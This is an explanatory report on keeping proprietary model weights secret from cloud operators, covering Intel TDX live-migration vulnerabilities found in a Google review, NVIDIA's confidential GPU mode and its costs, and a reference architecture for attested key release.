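If the guest's page cache holds a model, the target host receives a complete encrypted copy of the weights. The operator can keep this copy, but needs that migration's session key to decrypt it.

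Heracles, the attack on AMD's guests, depends on identical data producing identical ciphertext. Swidowski and colleagues looked for a similar leak in TDX migration, since a host might export the same page several times and compare the ciphertexts. They found that the module encrypts every export with a new counter value, so the ciphertexts differ even if the page hasn't changed. They estimated that making the counter repeat would take about 2,285 years.

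The migration guests are part of the trusted computing base, like the migration agents in AMD's design. A malicious one could give the session key to the operator. Intel publishes the code of a reference migration guest, and Intel's instructions show that whoever builds it can supply their own policy. The module doesn't check that the migration guest is Intel's version or set rules for the policy. It only records which guest and policy the operator used, and the customer has to decide whether to accept them.

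### Scope and methods of the Google and Intel review

Google's engineers examined version 1.5 of the TDX module over five months in 2025. They concentrated on two additions, live migration and a feature that lets a guest run smaller virtual machines inside itself. The module had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, of which 8,034 were definitions and tables, including those for migration.

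The team reviewed the module's functions by hand, starting with what had changed since version 1.0. Unlike in an earlier Google review, they had a server that could run TDX, and they built a toolkit to test suspected flaws on it. Two conventional code analysis programs were of little help.

Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was more useful. The engineers had it check 97 functions for one type of flaw, which took about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates and many others were wrong. Three days of sorting left 16 distinct cases. Intel had already fixed nine of them, two could not be exploited on current processors, and five were new. Three of the review's five vulnerabilities came from these new cases.

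The review left out several things that matter to the security of a migration. It did not cover the migration guest, which Google considered unfinished, or the parts of Linux that manage TDX guests. It also excluded attacks based on observing which memory a guest uses. The engineers could not examine MCHECK, Intel firmware that verifies a server's configuration, because Intel does not publish the firmware's source code.

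### The five vulnerabilities

| Flaw and severity (out of 10) | Cause | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 (7.9) | The host could interrupt an import, and the module did not protect the settings already imported | The host can read and alter a migratable guest | The module blocks ordinary set-up once an import begins |
| CVE-2025-32007 (4.4) | A size calculation in the import code could go wrong | Up to 8 KB of the module's own memory leaks | Intel moved a check to the right place |
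| CVE-2025-27572 (4.1) | The processor could run ahead of a range check when a guest accessed certain registers | The module's memory leaks one bit at a time | A barrier makes the processor wait for the check |
| CVE-2025-32467 (4.1) | Two functions for managing keys could use a variable before the module had set it | Partial information about memory leaks | The module sets the variable first |
| CVE-2025-27940 (4.1) | The processor could run ahead of a range check when the host linked a migration guest | Partial information about memory leaks | A barrier makes the processor wait for the check |

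The three flaws with a score of 4.1 involve speculative execution. While a check is still in progress, a processor saves time by starting on the instructions it will probably need next. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker can sometimes work out secret data from these traces.

As on AMD's servers, leaks this small threaten keys rather than the weights themselves, because partial information is sometimes enough to break a key. Swidowski and colleagues point out that the module can access the migration keys and that leaking them would expose the whole guest.

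On February 10, Intel (2026) published an advisory on the five flaws and a sixth, found by its own staff, that could only disrupt the server.

### How a protected guest could become debuggable

The module can create a guest either by building a new one from settings the hypervisor supplies or by importing an existing one from encrypted data. The hypervisor may build a new guest with the debug flag on, which is useful to developers and harmless as long as no customer trusts the guest with secrets. An imported guest must have the flag off.

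CVE-2025-30513 let the two processes interfere with each other. Importing a guest's fixed settings takes some time, so the module allows the host to interrupt the import and resume it later. During an interruption, the module still treated the guest as not yet set up, so the functions for building a new guest remained available. The module checked the imported settings when they arrived but not again at the end of the import. A compromised target host could therefore turn on the debug flag without the module detecting it.

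This could happen even if all the other protections were working, with an honest source host, genuine migration guests and a correctly configured customer guest. The customer would already have checked an attestation report and released the key to the weights. According to SecurityWeek, Google's engineers stressed that a migration can happen at any point in a guest's life, including after attestation.

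The debug flag would give the host access to all of the guest's main memory, including any copies of the weights and the key to the disk. Unlike Heracles, it would let the host copy memory in bulk. Even at 1 gigabyte per second, copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take less than two and a half minutes. The flaw did not expose weights that were only in GPU memory.

An attacker needed administrator rights on the host, which the operator's staff have. Intel rates the attack's complexity as low. The attacker needed control of only one server, because the source and target of a migration can technically be the same machine.

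Intel's fix adds a state to the module's record of each guest. A guest enters this state as soon as its import begins, and the module then rejects the calls that build a new guest. The five flaws affected module versions up to 1.5.20 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, and up to 2.0.12 on the other Xeon 6 models. They are fixed as of version 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 in the older series and 2.0.14 in the newer one.

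Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against customers of its confidential VMs. None of its customers were exposed to CVE-2025-30513, because Google had never enabled live migration of TDX guests in production. These findings cover only Google's cloud. There is no public report of an attack elsewhere, but other operators' customers cannot assume that their provider checked as thoroughly.

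### What the customer can check

The operator sets the migratable flag when it creates a guest, but the customer can see the flag in the attestation report and withhold the key to the weights if it is on. The module won't export a guest that isn't migratable, so CVE-2025-30513 posed no danger to customers who released the key only to non-migratable guests. This check works even if the operator is dishonest, provided that the module and the attestation system are sound. Google Cloud keeps unalterable copies of attestation reports in its logs, so customers can also see whether their earlier guests were migratable.

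A customer who serves a model on a GPU in confidential mode loses very little by refusing migration, because live migration doesn't work in that mode. The customer should still check the flag, because the GPU's limitation doesn't prevent the module from moving the guest's main memory off the host.

Turning migration off did not fully protect a customer's guest, because a hostile host could exploit CVE-2025-32007 with guests of its own. Hania and colleagues had earlier found a flaw that let an operator forge a guest's attestation data during a migration. The operator could make a migratable guest under its own control look like a customer's guest, even one with migration turned off. The customer would then have sent the key to the operator's guest.

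The customer therefore also has to check which version of the module is running. Every component in the trusted computing base has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a vulnerability. After a serious flaw, Intel can also update its attestation data so that older versions show up as less secure. It began doing this once the February flaws were public, but customers still have to decide whether to reject an outdated server.

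Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the module in August. They affect versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, so the versions that fixed the February flaws do not fix these. Intel gives the most serious one a score of 7.0 and says it could disclose information and give an attacker more privileges. A customer who set a minimum version in February and never raised it would accept a server with known flaws.

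Customers who want live migration also need to check who built the migration guest and whether the policy rules out target hosts with old firmware. If it doesn't, a fully updated guest could move to a vulnerable server. The guest gets no alert when it moves or when the host's firmware changes, so customers can't tell when to request a new report. Swidowski and colleagues call this a critical gap, because customers have to trust the operator to install updates promptly. Requesting reports at regular intervals would narrow the gap, but a customer who receives a report after a migration can't take back a key that the guest already holds.

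### How much public review has achieved

Intel presents the review as evidence that TDX is becoming more secure. Valamehr (2026), who directs one of Intel's security research teams, argues in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that no product can be absolutely secure and that products get stronger as more people examine them. Valamehr says that Google also flagged 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

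Much evidence supports this view. Intel has published the module's source code and let two large cloud companies look for flaws and describe them in detail. These companies buy Intel's processors and sell confidential VMs, so they have some interest in a favourable result, but their reports are critical. The engineers found CVE-2025-30513 before anyone is known to have used it, and Intel delivered fixes before it became public. By contrast, the operator can read an ordinary guest's memory by design, which no update will change.

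The record so far does not suggest that the flaws are running out, however:

| Review | Version | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Intel, 2023 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Microsoft and Intel, 2024 | 1.5 | 6, of which 4 concerned migration |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | 1.5 | 5 |

The reviews differed in scope and method, so the falling numbers don't prove that the module is getting safer. The 2023 review took nine months and considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to Security Affairs' *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX*. Microsoft's researchers spent four months and considered 29. They found that the import code lacked several checks, a flaw that also scored 7.9. Intel added the checks, and a year later Google found CVE-2025-30513 in the same part of the module.

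Some of the trusted code also remains closed to outsiders. Google acknowledged in 2023 that parts of its review relied on trust because it could not access the processor's microcode (the low-level instructions built into the chip).

Google did its work in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Intel supplied the corrected module between September and December. Intel delayed public disclosure until February 2026 because cloud providers needed several months to test and install the update, and customers needed time to adjust their attestation policies. During those months, customers outside the process could not have known to refuse migratable guests.

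Updates may become easier to install. Version 1.5 lets an operator replace the module by pausing the guests instead of shutting them down, and *x86/virt/tdx* (Gao, 2026) documents how to update the module under Linux. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* show that Google had applied the fixes across its servers by the day of each disclosure, in February and August. Providers with fewer engineers may take longer.

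Review can make the existing code safer, but Intel keeps adding functions. Swidowski and colleagues warn that each new one gives attackers more to work with, even on servers where no customer uses it. They recommend server-wide switches for turning off functions such as migration, with the settings shown in the attestation report. The migratable flag currently applies only to a single guest, so an attacker can still reach the import code by creating other guests. They also suggest rewriting the module in a language such as Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors possible in C.

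The reviews give owners of valuable weights reason to prefer TDX to an ordinary virtual machine, but not to rely on every part of it. The most serious flaw reported in the 2026 review was in live migration, which these owners can do without.

### The migration guest and cloud support in 2026

The migration guest that Google considered unready may never be widely used in its present form. In November 2025, Intel published a draft that replaces it with an extension of the TDX module (Intel, 2025). Like the migration guest, the extension authenticates the other host, checks the policy and exchanges keys. Customers would no longer have to vet a migration guest that the operator selected.

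The policy would also be harder to change, because the hypervisor would register a hash of it while creating the guest, and nobody could replace it during the guest's lifetime. The hash would appear in the attestation report, and the extension would not start a migration under a different policy. The operator could still propose a poor policy, so customers would have to read it before accepting the hash.

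Intel's draft separates the extension from the rest of the module, so that a flaw in the extension should not compromise the module. Every migratable guest would still depend on the extension, because it handles the session keys. The change moves the migration guest's work into Intel's software, which will need its own review.

The draft does not commit Intel to a product. In autumn 2026, Intel's documentation page still listed it for community review, next to a guide to the older migration guest that dates from 2023. In *Improving TDX Linux integration*, a talk proposed for a Linux conference that October, Reshetova (2026) says Intel made big changes to TDX migration and attestation over the previous year after feedback from Linux developers. Because the design is still changing, operators who use standard Linux probably can't offer TDX live migration yet.

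On Google Cloud, TDX guests still stop for host maintenance. Intel's design would let Google move them to another host with their memory encrypted, but Google has not turned migration on.

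## NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode

A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU still exposes model weights to the host, both in the shared pages they pass through on the way to the GPU and in GPU memory. In 2023, NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 GPU to protect the weights in both places.

### How a host reaches an ordinary GPU's memory

A CPU reaches a GPU over PCIe through several windows, or ranges of addresses, including one for the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings, and one for its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host's administrators can freely read and change both while the GPU is in its normal mode.

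The operator can also have the host move the GPU from one guest to another, and GPU memory can keep its old contents until something overwrites them. If the host doesn't erase the memory first, the next guest may be able to read the previous guest's weights. An operator who wants those weights can give the GPU to its own guest next.

### How an H100 starts in confidential mode

The mode works only with a confidential VM, because the guest handles the weights before the GPU gets them. On AMD servers, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires only plain SEV but recommends SEV-SNP.

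Starting the GPU involves these steps:

1. The operator turns the mode on and resets the GPU. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has erased it.
2. The GPU's built-in security processors start one after another, and the GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. Some of this firmware comes from the driver in the guest, through memory that the host can change, so the GPU makes its own copy and checks that.
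3. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from it.
4. The guest's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a key exchange that an eavesdropper cannot follow. From this secret they derive 44 keys, of which 32 protect bulk copies between the guest and the GPU.
5. The guest requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. After that, the customer's software marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

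The report depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacturing. The report contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the checking software compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The software also checks with NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved.

The customer should check the GPU's attestation report, because the operator chooses the GPU's mode. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode, which keeps the encryption but opens the performance counters and other data paths that debugging tools need. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer mode is marked as ready from the start, so it accepts work without attestation. If the customer requests a report, the check fails.

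The firewall hides most of the GPU from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 megabytes of the control-register window, 4 bytes at a time. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value, and most of the others returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 of the 4.2 million locations still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not publicly explained what all of those locations do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why the host needs them.

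Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians inspect the hardware even when the main system is off. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that in confidential mode, the GPU gives this controller only basic health information and disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

### How the weights get into the GPU

The weights still cross shared pages in confidential mode, but NVIDIA's software uses these pages as staging buffers that contain only encrypted data:

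1. The guest decrypts the weight file in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software in the guest encrypts a piece of it with a session key and writes the result to a staging buffer.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the piece, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region.

Data leaving the GPU goes through the same steps in reverse. The cipher is AES-256-GCM, which adds a tag to each piece so that the receiver can detect changes. Both sides also count the pieces and use the count in the encryption. If the host sends an old piece again, its tag no longer matches. Identical pieces also produce different ciphertexts, so the host cannot identify them by comparing ciphertexts. Heracles used such comparisons on AMD's processors.

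Programs running on the GPU can't bypass the copy engines. Once a program has used the protected region, the GPU stops it from accessing any memory outside that region.

The guest's CPU has to do its half of the encryption in software, which is slow. The planned replacement is TDISP, an industry standard that lets a guest give a GPU access to its private memory after attesting it, while the hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for encrypting the connection, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell.

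### Is GPU memory itself encrypted?

Asad and Grunseid say that GPU memory is encrypted, while Jain and colleagues say that only a barrier protects it. Nertney may have encouraged the first view by mentioning keys that "encrypt/decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the rest of Nertney's explanation is about data entering and leaving the GPU.

On the H100, H200, B200 and B300, the weights are almost certainly unencrypted in GPU memory, and only the firewall keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues state that data must be readable there for the GPU to process it. Yin and Wang's performance study of Blackwell GPUs, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), also describes a firewall rather than encryption, but it relies partly on Gu and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid's statement is weaker evidence because they tested only speed.

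Yin and Wang also found that a B300 took only 0.12% longer in confidential mode to do 96,000 matrix multiplications on data already in its memory. This is consistent with the GPU not encrypting its memory but doesn't prove it, since hardware can encrypt memory quickly.

A better clue is in NVIDIA's release notes, which say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, encrypts the traffic to those chips. The notes don't say this about Hopper GPUs or the B200, whose memory is inside the package and much harder to tap.

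A host that tries to read the weights on an H100 therefore gets no data, rather than ciphertext. This protects the weights as well as encryption would, as long as the firewall is not bypassed. If a flaw in the GPU's firmware let someone past the firewall, they could read the weights without a key. Erasing GPU memory at each reset is also essential, because the data there is unencrypted and destroying the session keys would not make it unreadable.

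A physical attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against this attack, but Gu and colleagues consider it difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

### Servers with several GPUs

The first version of NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode allowed one GPU per guest. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. Models that large need several GPUs, which exchange data through NVIDIA's fast links (NVLink) and switches (NVSwitch).

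| | One GPU | Protected PCIe on Hopper | Several GPUs on B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per guest | 1 | All 8 in the server | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | None | Readable | Encrypted |
| Control of the NVSwitches | Not needed | The guest | The host |

On Hopper, NVIDIA supported confidential guests with multiple GPUs through a mode called Protected PCIe. The operator gives one guest all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches, so that no other customer shares the connections. NVIDIA leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, citing performance, so anyone who could tap NVLink or a switch could read it. While a model is answering requests, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, but weights can cross NVLink too, for example if a loader reads the model once and distributes it among the GPUs. The host's software should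 not be able to read this traffic, because the switches are assigned to the guest. The remaining risk comes mainly from people with physical access to the server.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), this works with up to eight GPUs on B200 and B300 servers. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s and found that encryption made large transfers 10–18% slower and increased the delay for a small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

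With encrypted NVLink, several customers can share a server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential guests at the same time on one B300 server. Each guest had two GPUs, and only those two were visible to it. In a guest with two GPUs, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as between the guest's main memory and a GPU.

Sharing the switches also leaves the host in control of them. A program on the host, Fabric Manager, divides the GPUs into groups and sets the routes for their traffic. The customer can attest the guest and each GPU and see which GPUs are connected, but the attestation evidence does not cover Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routes in the switches. If the encryption works, a hostile host that misdirects traffic should obtain only ciphertext. Even so, the customer has to trust the operator's set-up more than with a single GPU, which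 needs no switches. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest, and having it sign the routes.

### What the host can still observe

The most detailed independent examination of the mode is the one by Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They first published it in July 2025. NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware secret, so they added monitoring code to the open parts of its driver, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor. They tested a single H100 attached to an SEV-SNP guest and looked at six kinds of transfer:

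| Transfer | What NVIDIA protects | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which are readable and changeable |
| Small copies through the control processor | The data | How long a copy takes, which hints at its size |
| Reports of memory errors | The reports | When a new report arrives |
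| Moving memory pages between CPU and GPU | The data and most commands | Queue positions and completion signals in the channel that sets this up |
| Orders to erase memory | A signature prevents changes | The orders themselves, and the completion signals, which are changeable |
| CUDA, including bulk copies of weights | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The leaks exposed metadata about transfers, not the weights or other contents. From the headers, the host can tell when the guest sends commands and sometimes guess their type. In the timing test of 4,394 copies, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range.

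The possibility of changing data is more serious. A hostile host that altered the queue positions might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands the guest sent, although it cannot create new ones. A false completion signal might make the driver treat memory as erased when the GPU hasn't finished erasing it. The firewall would still keep the host out of that memory. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack using either weakness to obtain a customer's data.

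Model weights travel through CUDA, so its transfers are the most important ones to check. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and inferred that it must encrypt bulk data, but they could not confirm this by tracing the data itself. Asad and Grunseid later supplied some evidence. While copying 8.25 gigabytes from a B200 to its guest, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which together handled 8.44 gigabytes, as we would expect if NVIDIA encrypts every piece. They tested copies out of the GPU, whereas weights mostly go in, but both directions use staging buffers.

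Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommended encrypting the metadata as well, and either making all commands take the same time or adding random delays. They don't describe a reply from NVIDIA, but they noticed one change in newer drivers. Earlier drivers signed orders to erase memory with a key that also had other uses, while newer ones have two keys reserved for erasure, one for signing and one for encrypting. The encryption key was not yet in use, so NVIDIA may be planning to hide these orders, but the other leaks may still exist.

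### What the mode costs

If confidential mode is slow, customers have a reason to leave it off. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal inference performance. The 2026 benchmarks range from almost no loss to more than a third:

| Model | Hardware | Load | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, tuned software | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
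| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 B200s, tuned software | 32 requests at once, long answers | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s, tuned software | 32 requests at once, short answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300, standard software | 128 requests at once | 21% | Yin and Wang |
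| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300, one setting changed | 128 requests at once | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 B300 | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |

Mozilla's *Anonym* team tested an older GPU, an H100 on Google Cloud, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Mistral-7B lost 15% of its throughput at 10 requests per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17% at 5 requests per second. The team reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the slower speed. The first word of an answer also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively.

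NVIDIA's figure of 98% of normal throughput is close to its best result. Only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length it tested reached 98%. The median loss was 3.5%.

The figures vary so much because the GPU computes at almost full speed and only communication with it slows down. On a B200, each piece of work that the CPU submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid tested a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, which submits about 185 pieces of work for each step of generating text. The extra time per step is then

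185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The extra 2.2 milliseconds made a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds about 50% longer and cut throughput by a third. The same delay matters less when each step handles more requests. CUDA graphs, which bundle many pieces of work into one submission, remove most of the delay.

Serving software also normally copies the finished words out of the GPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for each copy, so this overlap disappears, which caused the 34–39% loss for Qwen3-8B. Yin and Wang recovered more than half of their loss by turning off the attempted overlap in vLLM. NVIDIA has contributed a change to SGLang, another serving program, that moves the waiting to a separate thread. When Asad and Grunseid used this and other fixes with a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200, the loss was within measurement error at most loads.

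With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic still adds overhead. This overhead is highest while the GPUs process a prompt, so it has a larger effect when answers are short.

Loading a whole model into the GPU slows down the most in confidential mode. On the B300, the transfer speed over one connection fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Loading GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by spreading the transfer over several connections opened in advance.

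NVIDIA, Phala (where Yin and Wang work) and Asad and Grunseid's company all have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Their results still agree that the mode reduces performance by a few percent on a well-tuned server, and may reduce it far more if a customer just turns it on. Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

### What each host function obtains

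The following table applies to a GPU that is in confidential mode and has passed attestation.

| Host function | What the operator obtains | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading GPU memory through PCIe | Nothing from the protected region | The firewall |
| Recording PCIe traffic or dumping staging buffers | Ciphertext and metadata | Encryption |
| Dumping the guest's main memory | At most ciphertext from private pages, and no GPU memory | The CPU's encryption, and the fact that dumps leave out GPU memory |
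| Giving the GPU to another guest | Erased memory | The lock and erasure at reset |
| Turning confidential mode off | Erased memory, and the job stops | The lock and erasure at reset |
| Using the management controller | Basic health data | The GPU blocks other access |
| Live migration or a GPU checkpoint | Nothing | NVIDIA does not support these functions |
| Tapping NVLink | Readable traffic on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell | Encryption, on Blackwell only |

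vGPUs are missing from the table. In 2023, Nertney listed them among the planned uses of confidential mode, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes cover only passthrough. This matters because the host's driver can normally read a vGPU's memory.

The easiest way around all these barriers is to take control of the guest. The guest's driver holds the session keys and can make the GPU copy out anything in GPU memory, so the attacker doesn't need to break the GPU's own protections. Any flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX that gives the host control of a guest therefore also endangers the weights on the GPU.

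Even a flaw that only lets the host read the guest's memory could expose the weights. If the operator had recorded the staging buffers while the model was loading, and the same session keys were still in the guest's memory, the operator could probably use them to decrypt the recording. Replacing the keys regularly and deleting the old ones would limit this risk. As of August 2025, NVIDIA's software could not replace the keys in a running guest on Blackwell or in Protected PCIe mode. For Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA told customers to shut the guest down and start it again to get new keys.

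## Serving a proprietary model on other people's servers

Most developers of proprietary models keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and buyers send requests over the internet. Some buyers prefer to run the model in their own data centre so that their data never leaves it. The developer then has to deliver the weights to a company that controls the hardware and may want to keep a copy.

NVIDIA has a reference architecture for running a proprietary model on someone else's servers, last updated in June 2026. It combines a confidential VM, a GPU in confidential mode and attested key release. A key service releases the key to the weights only after an attestation report has passed the developer's policy. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. The buyer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the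 system may log.

The developer builds the guest image, the set of files the guest starts from. The operator, which is the buyer or a firm it hires, runs the host. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator is responsible for keeping the service available but must not get readable weights, keys or guest memory. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore requires every component that can access readable weights to be inside the attested guest.

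### From delivery to the first request

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a Dell test server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* assigns one GPU to each guest on this server. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, which is too large for one GPU, but it fits at 1 byte per parameter, when it takes up 70 gigabytes. Larger models need one of the multi-GPU servers that NVIDIA also lists. Suppose the developer delivers the 70-gigabyte version.

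The developer encrypts the weights and either includes them in the guest image, puts them on storage that the guest can reach, or lets the guest download them after it starts. The operator can copy the encrypted file and keep it indefinitely. The copy is useless without the key, but the operator can decrypt it if the key leaks, even years later.

Before launch, the host has to pass the checks in NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, which cover the CPU's memory protection, secure boot and the GPU's firmware. The operator puts the GPU into confidential mode and assigns it to the guest by passthrough, because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPUs in this set-up. The guest starts without a key, so even a readable dump of its memory at this point would contain no usable weights.

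The guest then has to prove what it is, in the sequence set out in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. A verifier sends the guest a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. Software in the guest collects reports from the CPU and the GPU, along with measurements of the guest itself, all tied to the nonce.
3. The verifier compares them with the values that the developer approved. It rejects unexpected firmware, a changed guest, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
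4. The key service checks the guest's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the guest over an encrypted channel.
5. The guest decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPU and starts accepting requests.

The operator can record all of these messages. The reports contain no secrets, and an old report won't work again because the next check uses a new nonce. The message with the key is encrypted for the guest. During loading, the operator can copy ciphertext from the guest's private memory and from the staging buffers, plus the metadata that Gu and colleagues found.

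NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes, which runs each group of containers in its own small confidential VM and releases keys in much the same way.

A weak point of the plan is that the key service runs on the buyer's premises. In NVIDIA's sequence, the developer uploads the key and the policy to a key-management system there. NVIDIA leaves the policy under the developer's control and by default does not let the people who run the key service administer the host. This separation is essential, because an operator who could edit the policy could approve its own guest and receive the key without attacking any hardware. The developer would be safer running the key service itself, but then an outage or a broken connection would keep the buyer's model from restarting.

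### Patching the host and starting again

While the model serves requests, the operator sees the data needed to keep the machine running. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists processor load, memory use, GPU health and mode, response times and error counts. None of this data should include prompts, answers, weights or keys.

If the host's kernel needs a security patch that requires a reboot, the guest has to stop, because GPU confidential mode doesn't support live migration. Most confidential VMs on Google Cloud have to stop in this situation too.

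When the guest stops, the processor discards the key to the guest's memory, so any ciphertext left in DRAM or in an earlier dump becomes permanently unreadable. The GPU erases its memory when it resets. The operator still has the encrypted weight file it started with and whatever the guest wrote to disk.

Stopping the guest is safer for the weights than migrating it. No second host receives the guest's memory, and no migration agent or migration guest handles keys to that memory, so flaws like the one Google found in TDX migration do not apply. The buyer loses the service while the host reboots and the model loads, unless a second server takes over.

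After the patch, the new guest has no key and has to pass attestation again. Whether it passes depends on what the operator changed. New processor or GPU firmware changes the attestation evidence, but a new host kernel doesn't change the guest's measurements, because the hypervisor is outside the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells the parties to update the approved values before the key service releases production keys again. If the operator installs firmware that the developer hasn't yet approved, the model stays offline.

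Developers can use the same rule to force updates, by withdrawing approval from firmware with a known flaw. But the rule only takes effect the next time a guest starts. A running guest already has the key, so an operator that wants to exploit the old firmware can avoid restarting it. The emergency shut-off in NVIDIA's plan has the same limit, since it stops the release of keys but doesn't recall keys already released. A developer could address this by building the guest to request renewed approval every few hours and erase the weights if none arrives.

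Old guest images pose a similar risk. NVIDIA advises keeping the measurements of the previous image so that the operator can return to it if an update fails. If that image has a security flaw, the operator can start it, receive the key and attack the guest through the flaw. The developer therefore has to withdraw approval from an old image as soon as it learns of a security flaw in it.

Operators may also find it hard to keep the host patched. The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, lack full host support for SEV-SNP and TDX, so operators need special builds. Ubuntu added standard host support for SEV-SNP in version 25.04 and for TDX in 25.10.

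### What can leak from inside the guest

Memory encryption keeps the host out of the guest, but it doesn't limit what the guest writes to disk or sends over the network. An ordinary server image contains many programs that do both:

| Path | How it could expose the weights | What a locked-down image does | What engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash dumps | The guest writes its memory to an unencrypted disk or sends it to a monitoring service | Turns dumps off, or keeps them in encrypted memory | Evidence of what went wrong |
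| Logs and debug traces | They may record keys or download credentials | Records only metrics and error codes | Details of the request that failed |
| Debugging tools | Anyone who can attach one to the model server can read its memory | Leaves them out, along with logins and the command line | Inspection of a live fault |
| Management agents | They can add accounts or run commands on the operator's instructions | Leaves them out | Remote repair and automatic updates |
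| Flawed serving code | A malicious request could run the attacker's code in the guest | Contains less software, but cannot rule out flaws | Quick fixes without a new image |

A dump made inside the guest can expose more than one made from the host, because the guest's own software sees its memory unencrypted. If the guest's kernel crashes, Linux can write all of the guest's memory, including the page cache, to a file. On an unencrypted disk, that file would give the operator the same data as a dump of a virtual machine without memory encryption.

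The image described in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* contains only the model server, the attestation software, the GPU libraries and a few supporting parts. Remote logins are disabled. Temporary files with readable data stay in the guest and disappear at shutdown. NVIDIA's template puts the model's temporary files in memory rather than on disk, which is important because an operator can cut the power before any clean-up program runs.

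NVIDIA's FLARE, software for training a model across several organisations, uses a similar guest. The guest has no command line, keeps data on encrypted disk partitions and opens only approved network ports.

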